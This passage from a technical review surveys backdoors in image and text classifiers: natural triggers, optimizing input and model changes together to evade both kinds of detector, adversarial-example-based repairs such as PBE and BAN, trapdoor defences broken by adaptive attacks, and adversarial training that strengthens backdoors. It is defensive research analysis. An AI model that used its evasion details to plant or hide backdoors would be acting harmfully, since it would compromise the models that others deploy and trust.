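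The patch results are much harder to dismiss. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made one ImageNet classifier assign the target label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. All 14 text classifiers had triggers of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time. In one case, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of film reviews.

Tao and colleagues also examined five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different limit $\epsilon$. With the smaller limits, they still found acceptable patch triggers with success rates above 70%. At $\epsilon=5$, the only patch they found exceeded the acceptable size, but the network classified only 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained network.

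The results for filter-like triggers were less regular. The success rate was 20% at $\epsilon=1$, where clean accuracy was 70.4%, but 60% at $\epsilon=3$. These results show that resistance to ordinary adversarial examples does not guarantee resistance to natural backdoors, but with only one network per setting, they don't establish that stronger adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable.

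### Size, discovery and durability

The size of a change depends on how one measures it. The usual limit for adversarial examples caps how much any one pixel can change, though every pixel may change slightly. Patches can instead be limited by the number of pixels they change, with no cap on how much each of those pixels changes. Planted triggers can meet either limit, since attackers have used both faint overlays and stickers.

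Natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. Tao and colleagues compare their 22-by-22-pixel patch with a planted trigger of about 48 by 48 pixels. The comparison is somewhat uneven because their search kept the patch small, whereas the attacker simply chose a size. Even so, it shows that a small, effective pattern can't be treated as a sign of tampering.

Secrecy is a better contrast, though only at the start. The attacker knows the planted trigger, and everyone else has to search for it. Finding a natural trigger also takes a search, but anyone with the weights and a few hundred images can run it. In both cases, the searcher doesn't know in advance what the pattern looks like. The same search on a backdoored model may return an alternative trigger instead of the planted one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a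 planted backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, gives its owner adversarial examples nobody else can feasibly compute. Secrecy would then permanently separate the attacker from everyone else, but a tester with no example to examine couldn't use it as a criterion.

A trigger's durability can provide some evidence of whether it was planted. A detector called STRIP blends an input with many clean images and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A typical planted trigger still produces the target label after blending. Tao and colleagues applied STRIP to natural patch triggers that worked on images of any class, and it missed at least 20% of the triggered images on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. They explain that a planted trigger is usually foreign to the training images and stands out, while a natural one consists of features the model learned from ordinary images and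 gets lost among similar features.

A pattern that survives blending is therefore more likely to be a planted trigger. If the pattern doesn't survive, that is weaker evidence that the model is clean, because attackers can design triggers that this test misses.

The effect of compression should depend mainly on the form of the pattern. JPEG compression discards fine detail first. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in 20 models that worked mostly through such detail, with an average success rate of 89.4%, and compression would probably weaken them. The Post-it note on a stop sign in the BadNets experiment was large and plain, and it still worked after a camera had photographed it. A natural patch of similar size and contrast might survive just as well.

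### Whether a trigger proves tampering

A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. If a search finds one in all 56 normally trained models, a tester learns almost nothing about a suspect model's history by finding one there too. The tester would need more specific evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data or a pattern that clean models of the same kind don't share.

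Whether the tester has found a backdoor depends on the definition. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effect, explicitly disregarding its origin. They compare it to a vulnerability in ordinary software, which an intruder can exploit whether a programmer planted it or created it by mistake. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) likewise describes natural backdoors in models that analyse program code, and compares their effect with that of injected ones.

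In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) define AI trojans as malicious backdoors that somebody deliberately embedded. They still discuss "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and say that these make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also defines backdoors as injected, so a pattern in an honestly trained model falls outside its definition.

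The definition by effect is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, because an intruder who can put a patch on a camera image can exploit the weakness whatever its origin. Origin matters more when deciding whether to accuse a supplier, and it also matters when evaluating a detector. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which natural backdoors caused a scanner to flag many clean models as poisoned. These flags are false positives under the definition by origin, even though the scanner found real weaknesses. Similarly, someone testing a language model can mistake a jailbreak string, a text that gets a model to ignore its safety training, for a planted trigger.

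A backdoor's origin can also affect how well a repair works. Tao and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. It hardly affected natural backdoors, probably because they use the same features as normal classification. Retraining on newly generated patch triggers worked better. In one CIFAR-10 model, it lowered the success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

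A tester can try a suspicious pattern on other, independently trained models. If it works on them too, a natural backdoor is a plausible explanation. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five more with different architectures. Most succeeded over 70% of the time, which suggests that the shared training data was an important cause. But poison in a public dataset would also affect every model trained on it, so the comparison models need to be trained on data the tester trusts.

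### Changing the input and the model together

Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat adversarial examples and poisoned models as two ways of reaching the same goal. Their attacker may change the input, the model or both, and wants to solve

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{T}} \left[ \min_{x \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)} \ell(x, t_{x_0}; \theta) \right] .$$

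Here $\theta_0$ is the honest model's weights, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. For each original input $x_0$ in that set, $t_{x_0}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is the loss for that label. The inner minimum is taken over changes to the input, and the outer one over changes to the model. $\epsilon$ limits how much an input may change, and $\delta$ limits how much the model's answers on other inputs may change.

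If $\delta=0$, the model cannot change, so an attack on a single target is an ordinary adversarial example. If $\epsilon=0$, the inputs cannot change, so the attack is a poisoning attack. Requiring the same perturbation and the same target label for all inputs gives a backdoor. A trigger is therefore a universal perturbation that the attacker has also modified the model to respond to.

To get the same wrong answer, an attacker who changes the input less has to change the model more. A larger change to the input makes it look less like the original, and a larger change to the model does more damage to its other answers. Pang and colleagues measured this trade-off on four image datasets, using 1,000 test images from each and a randomly chosen wrong label for every image. They required the model to give that label with a fixed confidence and compared the change to the input with the damage to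 the model's other answers. They set the first measure to 1 for an attack that changes only the input, and the second to 1 for an attack that changes only the model.

Allowing a small change to either the input or the model greatly reduced the change needed in the other. On traffic signs, allowing an input change of 0.05 reduced the damage to the model's other answers by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, allowing damage of 0.1 reduced the necessary input change by 0.37. But the absolute amounts were often small. Changing only the traffic-sign model lowered its average accuracy by 0.27 points at 90% confidence, so halving that loss would save about 0.13 points.

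The paper offers a geometrical explanation. To misclassify an input without changing it, the attacker has to push a bulge in the boundary between two classes out far enough to reach it. Other inputs inside the bulge then get the wrong label too. If the attacker first moves the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs only $1-z$ of its former height. Pang and colleagues model it as the cap of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For a shallow cap, the volume is roughly proportional to

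$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2} .$$

In 50 dimensions, moving the input 5% of the way leaves about 27% of the volume. Real class boundaries aren't spheres, so this explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Changing both the input and the model also made attacks stronger. On pictures of skin lesions, an input change of 0.2 alone gave the wrong label an average probability of about 0.25, and a model change of 0.2 alone gave it about 0.4. The two changes together raised the probability above 0.8.

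A defence that examines only inputs or only models therefore covers only part of the attack. When Pang and colleagues increased the input change from 0 to 0.35 on the ImageNet subset, the share of attacks caught by a detector of unusual inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while the share caught by a detector of unusual models fell from 63% to 44%. An attacker can choose an input change between these extremes at which both kinds of detector do poorly. On CIFAR-10, at an input change of 0.23, two input detectors caught 29% and 43% of attacks, and the model detector caught 29%.

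Adversarial training, which defends only against manipulated inputs, had a similar weakness. After Pang and colleagues applied it to poisoned skin-lesion models, ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40% of the time. Inputs the attacker had prepared together with the model still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though their perturbations were limited to one-thirtieth the size.

Pang and colleagues examined the input and the model together by combining STRIP, which checks incoming inputs, with Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for possible triggers. They added the trigger Neural Cleanse found to a clean image, then blended the result with the incoming image in varying proportions. The model's answer should stay fairly steady across these blends if the incoming image also has a trigger, and change as the clean content takes over if it doesn't. Against a backdoor optimized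 to avoid both detectors, the combination did slightly better than STRIP alone, by less than 0.2 on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. Detection was especially difficult when the trigger was small.

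## What adversarial attacks find in a backdoored model

Anyone with a model's weights can compute adversarial examples for it. If a backdoor influences which examples an attack finds, a defender could use ordinary attack software to look for the backdoor or remove it without seeing the trigger.

### Wrong answers that favour the target label

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) applied an untargeted attack to 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images. This kind of attack pushes an image away from its correct label without choosing a new one. On a clean model, the wrong labels were spread about evenly across the other nine classes, or about 11% each. On models with a backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label. They tried each of the ten classes as the target, and the most common wrong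 label changed to match it every time.

The trigger in this experiment, WaNet, slightly warps the whole picture. Mu and colleagues saw the same pattern with other triggers, in all-to-all attacks and on traffic signs. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the pattern also holds for other attack methods and other ways of limiting the perturbation.

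Mu's team then checked whether adversarial examples and triggered images also have similar features, the numbers a network computes just before its last layer turns them into class scores. With the warping trigger, the average distance between the features of adversarial examples and those of triggered images was 48.1 when the adversarial examples were made on a clean model and 15.9 when they were made on the backdoored one, a drop of 67%. For three other triggers, the drop was between 29% and 42%.

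Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons, which goes a little beyond what they measured. Features at this depth largely determine the label, so two inputs that both get the target label must have somewhat similar features. In the paper's plot of these features, genuine images of the target class lie in the same area as the triggered and adversarial ones. The similarity may therefore come from the shared label as much as from the trigger.

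They suspect that a backdoor leaves the network with "backdoor neurons", which respond to the trigger and strongly raise the target score. An attack that follows the gradient alters the input in the direction that changes the answer fastest, so it would tend to activate these neurons.

They also prove a related result for a linear classifier, which computes its scores directly from the pixels. Let $P$ be the pattern that the trigger adds to an image, $n$ the number of poisoned examples, $K$ the number of classes, and $\tau$ the margin by which the classifier gets clean training images right. If $r$ is the adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ its component in the direction of $P$, then for a large enough margin

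$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\geq\; \frac{(\sqrt{2}-1)\,n|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}-1)^2 n^2|P|^4 + \left(n|P|^2 + \frac{\sqrt{2}K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}} .$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the trigger, so 1 would mean they point the same way. Mu and colleagues read the theorem as showing that the two are "very similar", but the right side never exceeds 0.383, however many poisoned examples there are, so at best the theorem guarantees an angle of no more than 67.5 degrees. A random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the theorem does show that the perturbation is closer to the trigger's direction than chance would explain. It can't test the explanation about backdoor neurons, because a linear classifier has no hidden neurons.

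### A conflicting result

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, also ran untargeted attacks on backdoored models and found that the target label was among the least common wrong answers. With the warping trigger on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of adversarial examples received it. Abad and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary between classes, and that for most images the backdoor's region isn't the nearest.

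The two groups trained their models differently. Abad's team briefly fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 model they attacked was about 79% accurate on clean images, compared with 94% for Mu's. Their warping backdoor was also weaker, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 99.5% for Mu's. But their BadNets patch succeeded 97% of the time, and the attack showed no preference there either, so weak backdoors can't be the whole reason. The size of the perturbation may also have contributed. Mu's team chose it separately for each kind of backdoor, while Abad's team used one small limit throughout, which may have kept the attack close to the nearest decision boundary.

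Until somebody runs both attacks on the same models, counting how often each wrong label appears is a weak test. A model whose errors are spread evenly across labels may still be backdoored. A surplus of one label is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove tampering, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found dominant labels in clean networks when they computed universal perturbations.

### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

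Mu and colleagues turned their observation into a repair method called Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE). It works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of labelled images. A defender who has no clean ones can draw them at random from the poisoned training data.
2. Run an untargeted attack on each image, and give the resulting adversarial example the label of the original image.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
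4. Fine-tune it again on the unaltered images, to win back the accuracy that step 3 cost.
5. If the set may contain poison, run all the training images through the original backdoored model and the repaired one, and compare the class scores. Keep the images on which the two models agree best, and return to step 2 with these.

A defender with clean images needs only one pass through steps 2 to 4.

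Step 3 is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target label. The backdoored model has learned to associate certain features with the target label. If the adversarial examples have those features but carry labels from every class, training on them teaches the model that the features don't indicate any particular class. Step 5 relies on this repair having partly worked. A poisoned image gets the target label from the backdoored model and, ideally, its true label from the repaired one, while a clean image gets similar scores from both. Because the early repairs are poor, the first rounds keep only the top 10% or 20% of the ranked training images, and later rounds keep up to 70%. In one run, a score for the quality of this ranking, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.25 to 0.93.

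The table gives the attack success rate (%) on CIFAR-10 before and after repair. Plain fine-tuning, neuron pruning (which removes neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor) and PBE all used the same clean images, about 5% of the training set.

| Trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Neuron pruning | PBE, clean images | PBE, no clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 11.3 |
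| Second picture mixed in (Blend) | 100.0 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Different pattern for each image (Input-Aware) | 99.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.5 | 12.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

PBE is only marginally better than neuron pruning when clean images are available. Its main advantage is that it also works without them, except against the patch, where the model still gave 11.3% of triggered images the target label. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to plant a patch backdoor, and that their filter misses some.

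On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The drop was larger on traffic signs, where repairing the model with the patch lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 94.4% when the repair used clean images and to 90.1% when it did not.

These results are better than a defender could expect, because the researchers adjusted the adversarial perturbations to each type of backdoor. Someone who had just downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know which type to prepare for.

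### Finding the worst case and training it away

PBE belongs to a family of repairs that solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} L(x+r,\, y;\, \theta) \right] .$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $r$ of size at most $\epsilon$ that most increases the loss $L$ for each image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimum is the repair, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the loss stays low even under this perturbation. PBE solves the problem only approximately, because it fine-tunes on a batch of adversarial examples computed on the current model and doesn't compute new ones until the next round.

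Adversarial training from scratch has the same form, and Niu and colleagues point out that PBE gradually turns into it. The worst perturbations exploit the backdoor in the first rounds, then the model's ordinary weaknesses once the backdoor is mostly gone. In one of their tests, on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor, PBE raised accuracy under attack by projected gradient descent from 0.2% to 50.6%. An extended version, which also averages the models from successive rounds and filters the images more strictly, raised it to 59.4%.

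Another repair, BAN, searches for the worst case inside the network. Abad and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning under adversarial noise applied to the neurons. Schematically, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\|\nu\| \leq \delta} L(x,\, y;\, \theta,\, \nu) \right] ,$$

where the image stays the same and $\nu$ is the noise. The noise has different effects on different neurons. When it disturbs neurons that belong to a backdoor, the model's answers move towards the target label. When it disturbs ordinary neurons, all the answers get worse to a similar degree. Fine-tuning reduces this difference. The defender doesn't have to guess what kind of change to an image the trigger makes, which is an advantage over a search through pixels.

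Repairs of this type vary in effectiveness. Niu and colleagues tested I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) on the same five backdoors. After repair with I-BAU, the backdoors still had success rates between 2% and 17% on CIFAR-10 and as high as 56% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With the single-pass version of PBE, the rates were below 2% on both. However, Niu and colleagues developed PBE and may have tuned it more carefully than I-BAU.

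A min-max repair can remove only the weaknesses that its inner search finds. Mu and Niu also judged success by the planted trigger, so their attack success rates don't show whether another pattern would still activate the backdoor.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues looked for such alternative triggers. They divide the network into two parts. The first, $\varphi$, turns an image into 512 features, and the second turns the features into class scores. They then take a set of correctly classified images and average the features twice, without the planted trigger ($\mu_{\text{clean}}$) and with it ($\mu_{\text{trig}}$). The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

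$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|} .$$

To check that $d$ captures what the trigger does, they took 100 clean images and moved their features along $d$ without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. The trigger's effect on this network, which was backdoored with a BadNets patch, is therefore close to a single straight shift of the features. But calculating $d$ requires the planted trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use $d$ to look for a backdoor.

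The argument that alternative triggers exist starts from the last layer. The target score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_t$. These weights can be split into a part along $d$ and a part $\hat{w}$ at right angles to it, so $w_t = v\,d + \hat{w}$. If a change to the image shifts its features by $\Delta$, the target score rises by

$$w_t \cdot \Delta = v\,(d \cdot \Delta) + \hat{w} \cdot \Delta = v\,\|\Delta\| \cos\alpha + \hat{w} \cdot \Delta ,$$

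where $\alpha$ is the angle between the shift and the backdoor direction.

Suppose the planted trigger shifts the features exactly along $d$ and adds 8 to the target score. A different change to the image causes a shift of the same length, but with a cosine of 0.7 to $d$ (an angle of about 46 degrees). Ignoring the last term, this shift adds $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$ to the target score. If the correct label was ahead by 4 and its score doesn't change, the target label now leads by 1.6. Any shift of this length with a cosine above 0.5 would have been enough, whatever pattern of pixels caused it.

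This reasoning assumes that the planted trigger shifts most images in roughly the same direction. It also assumes that a shift along $d$ raises the target score much more than the others, that the leftover term $\hat{w} \cdot \Delta$ is small, and that changes to the image other than the trigger can produce a shift along $d$.

The experiment with 100 images supports the assumption that $d$ raises the target score. Abad and colleagues expect the leftover term to be small because there are many features, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. But an attack's shift isn't random, so the term could be large in practice.

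The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Abad and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the network compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which the network reduces to 512 features. If this step were linear, there would be at least 2,560 independent ways to alter a triggered image without affecting its features. Many different images must then share the same features, but this doesn't guarantee that any of them is a small change to a clean photograph. According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The argument only makes them plausible, so the evidence that they exist has to come from the experiments.

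### Repairs that stop only the planted trigger

The same picture suggests how a repair could fail. Suppose fine-tuning shortens the shift caused by the planted trigger to a quarter of its length. The trigger then adds only 2 to the target score, too little to overcome a margin of 4, so the repair would pass a test with that trigger. But if the last layer still gives $d$ the same weight, another pattern that causes a full-length shift at a cosine of 0.7 still adds 5.6, which is enough to overcome the margin.

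Abad and colleagues tested this on three repairs. The simplest assumes that the defender has recovered the planted trigger. The defender adds it to correctly labelled images and fine-tunes the model on them. The second repair is BAN. The third, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tunes the model to match the internal activity of a clean network, which the researchers trained on the unpoisoned dataset. A defender who could train such a network would have little need to repair the backdoored model, because they could use the clean one instead.

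To find alternative triggers, they ran a gradient search that rewards a perturbation for making the target label more probable and for moving the features along $d$. These are the success rates (%) on repaired CIFAR-10 models:

| Planted backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
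| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

With ten classes, a success rate of about 10% is no better than chance. The planted triggers had mostly stopped working, while the alternative triggers succeeded on 63% to 88% of images. None of the BAN or NAD results reach the figure of over 90% given in the paper's introduction. Fine-tuning with the known trigger also reduced that trigger's success rate to about chance, except for the Input-Aware backdoor, but many alternatives remained highly effective.

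Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the alternative triggers by training the model on them with correct labels, much as PBE does with its adversarial examples. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the triggers used for this training still succeeded 97.7% of the time afterwards, and a fresh search found more that worked almost as often. This doesn't contradict the results of Mu and colleagues, who measured the planted trigger rather than the alternatives. But a low success rate for the planted trigger isn't enough to show that a model has been repaired.

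### Alternative trigger or ordinary adversarial example?

A simpler possible explanation for the results after repair is that the search found ordinary adversarial examples that lead to the target label but are unrelated to the backdoor.

The alternative triggers have the form of adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for every image and every model, whereas a trigger usually means one rule that works on most images. Their goal for future research is to find a single pattern that works across images and models, which they say would be the strongest evidence for their view.

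An attack that doesn't use the backdoor direction does just as well. Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial attack towards the target label on one type of network, with three datasets and four backdoors. At the largest perturbation size, this attack matched or beat their guided search in all twelve cases, with a tenth as many steps.

Abad and colleagues don't report the same attack on clean models, so a high success rate is hard to interpret. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, attacked models with and without a planted pattern. Nearly all their targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on models with the pattern, and about as often on those without. Their networks and settings were different from Abad and colleagues', but an 80% success rate on a repaired model isn't surprising if attacks succeed at least as often on undefended clean models. Abad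 and colleagues show that the planted trigger has no effect on their clean models, and infer that these have no backdoor region. That doesn't follow, because a clean model can have natural backdoors that respond to other patterns.

To solve this problem, Abad and colleagues propose measuring how closely an input's features align with $d$. Alignment should be high for an alternative trigger but not for an unrelated adversarial example. In their tests, the guided search always produced higher alignment than the standard attack, but it was designed to maximize alignment, so this only confirms that the search works. They also report that both methods reach similar levels, and take this as a sign that both find the backdoor.

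The similar levels could equally come from the shared label. The backdoor direction points towards features that the last layer classifies as the target label, so any input with that label is likely to show some alignment, even a genuine photograph of the target class. The paper's definitions have the same weakness. At one point, it defines the backdoor region as all features that receive the target label, so the region includes every successful targeted attack and every correctly classified photograph of the target class.

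Further experiments could separate the two explanations. Comparing the alternatives with genuine target-class images would show whether the alternatives have higher alignment. Another test is to remove the component along $d$ from the features of both an alternative and genuine target-class images, then run the last layer again. If only the alternative loses the target label, it depended on the backdoor. Attacking every label in turn would also help, since the target label should be easier to reach than the rest if the backdoor is still there.

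The experiments so far show that the repaired models were still easy to attack, but not that a remnant of the backdoor was the cause. In either case, a defender who only wants a safe model needs protection against small perturbations, and PBE provides some. In Niu's test with the Blend backdoor, half of the images kept their correct label under attack, so perturbations of the same kind and size could have made the model give the target label to at most the other half.

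### Trapdoors that catch attackers

Shan and colleagues based a defence on the tendency of adversarial attacks to find planted patterns. The model's owner deliberately plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, in the hope that searches for adversarial examples will converge on it. The owner knows which activations the trapdoor produces inside the network and can recognize inputs that produce similar ones.

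The owner plants the trapdoor by data poisoning, with a faint pattern $\Delta$ as the trigger and the class to be protected as the target label. The trapdoor's signature is the average of the features over images that contain the pattern:

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\varphi(x + \Delta)\right] .$$

Once the model is in use, the detector calculates the cosine between each new input's features and the signature of the label the model gave it. It raises an alarm if the cosine is above a threshold. The owner uses ordinary images to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

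Shan and colleagues tested six attack methods on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate, and at least 88% at a 2% rate. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.04 points, even in the face-recognition model, which needed 1,283 trapdoors.

The experiments include the comparison missing from Abad's. Adversarial examples resembled the trapdoor's signature much more than ordinary images did on traffic-sign models with a trapdoor, but there was no clear difference on the same kind of model without one. Adversarial examples computed on a clean model also worked at most 3% of the time on its counterpart with a trapdoor. A shared label is a less convincing explanation here than in the other studies, because the detector also compares genuine images of a class with that class's signature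 and rarely flags them. Together, these results are good evidence that planting a pattern can change which adversarial examples a targeted attack finds.

According to the accompanying theorem, an adversarial example will succeed if its features are similar to those of a trapdoored image. Detection depends on the converse, that successful adversarial examples will have such features. The experiments support this, but Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it, so an attacker may find adversarial examples that produce the target label without the trapdoor's features.

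After a conference had accepted the paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence, and the published version includes his results. His first attack, which used full knowledge of the trapdoor, succeeded undetected nearly 90% of the time on the digit models. A second attack, which did not need that knowledge, also broke the basic defence. Shan and colleagues reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 40% by comparing only a small random sample of neurons. Against the second attack, they also used several trapdoors per label. They describe these countermeasures as preliminary and expect stronger attacks.

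## Whether adversarial training prevents backdoors

A developer who suspects that some of the training data is poisoned could use adversarial training from the start to try to keep the model from learning the backdoor. This would require no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger. Researchers disagree about whether it works, and some have found that adversarial training makes backdoors stronger.

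A short argument suggests that it should work. Suppose a model gives the correct label to a test image $x$ and to every image that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ at any pixel. If the trigger changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, the triggered image is one of these, so the model labels it correctly too. The attack success rate therefore can't exceed the model's robust error, which is the share of images for which some change within the limit causes a mistake:

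$$\Pr[f(\tau(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t] \;\leq\; \Pr[\,f(x+r) \neq y \text{ for some } \|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon \mid y \neq y_t\,].$$

This guarantee holds however the attacker planted the backdoor. But it doesn't cover larger triggers, and it is weak when the robust error is high, as it usually is on tasks harder than classifying handwritten digits.

### Robust models that are easier to backdoor

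Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same kind of poisoned data, one normally and the other adversarially. The trigger was a sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They used a clean-label attack, poisoning 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and keeping the correct labels. The adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and up to 8 on the other datasets, where they run from 0 to 255.

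| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under adversarial attack (%) | Backdoor success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

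Adversarial training protected the networks against adversarial examples, but it raised the backdoor's success rate by 36 to 62 percentage points. The MNIST result is consistent with the argument above. The robust error there was about 7%, so a success rate of 67.2% means the sticker must have changed some pixels by more than the limit.

The pattern held in many variations. A single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. When Weng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the rates were 15.2% and 88.9%. They also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that provides a certificate for many images, which is a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer. On MNIST, this method raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. In theory, an attacker who controls the training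 can also defeat such certificates.

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each network learns to use. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive perturbation, such as an object's shape. A sticker that appears only on images of one class also survives, so the network learns to rely on it. The same sticker adds little in an ordinary network, because a correctly labelled picture of an airplane already contains enough evidence for "airplane".

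Their direct evidence for this is limited to maps showing which pixels influence the answer for one clean and one poisoned image. Another of their triggers, which removes the blue from a small region, also fits the explanation badly. Weng and colleagues consider it a brittle pattern rather than a robust one, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The size of the change to the pixels explains this increase better. Removing all the blue can change a pixel's blue value by up to 255, so a perturbation of 8 can't hide it, whether or not a person would notice.

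Features other than adversarial robustness can also make a network easy to backdoor. Weng's team added denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal activity, to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The resulting network had no resistance to adversarial examples, but the backdoor succeeded 99.6% of the time.

### Effects on poison filters

Weng and colleagues also tested two methods that try to remove poisoned images before the final training, by looking for images whose activations stand out from the rest of their class. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 5% of the training set poisoned, about half of the images that these filters removed were poisoned. Removing images of the target class at random would do equally well, because half of that class was poisoned. With 1% of the training set poisoned, 10.6% and 9.6% of the images that the two filters removed were poisoned,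 compared with 10% for random removal.

Weng's team compares these results with much better ones for mislabelled stickers and ordinary training. Because both the labels and the training method changed, the comparison can't show which change made the filters fail.

Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for possible triggers, worked better on adversarially trained models. Weng and colleagues used the patterns it found to retrain networks backdoored with a complex watermark. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in ordinarily trained networks and from 92.7% to 1.2% in adversarially trained ones. The comparison again mixes two kinds of labels, but it suggests that developers who use adversarial training should still scan the finished model.

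### Matching the training to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that Weng's conclusion depends on the kind and size of perturbation used in training. The usual kind changes each pixel's value by up to a fixed limit. Spatial adversarial training instead moves pixels slightly, which bends the picture. Gao and colleagues compared these and two other kinds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

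No single kind of adversarial training stopped every backdoor. The last column of the table gives results for composite adversarial training, which combines pixel-value changes with spatial changes.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Pixel-value training | Spatial training | Success rate after composite training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Fails except at a very large limit | Works | 2.6 |
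| Patches in four corners, with correct labels | Poor | Works | 0.2 |
| Cartoon mixed into the whole image | Works | Mostly fails | 3.7 |
| Slight warping | Works | Works | 1.8 |

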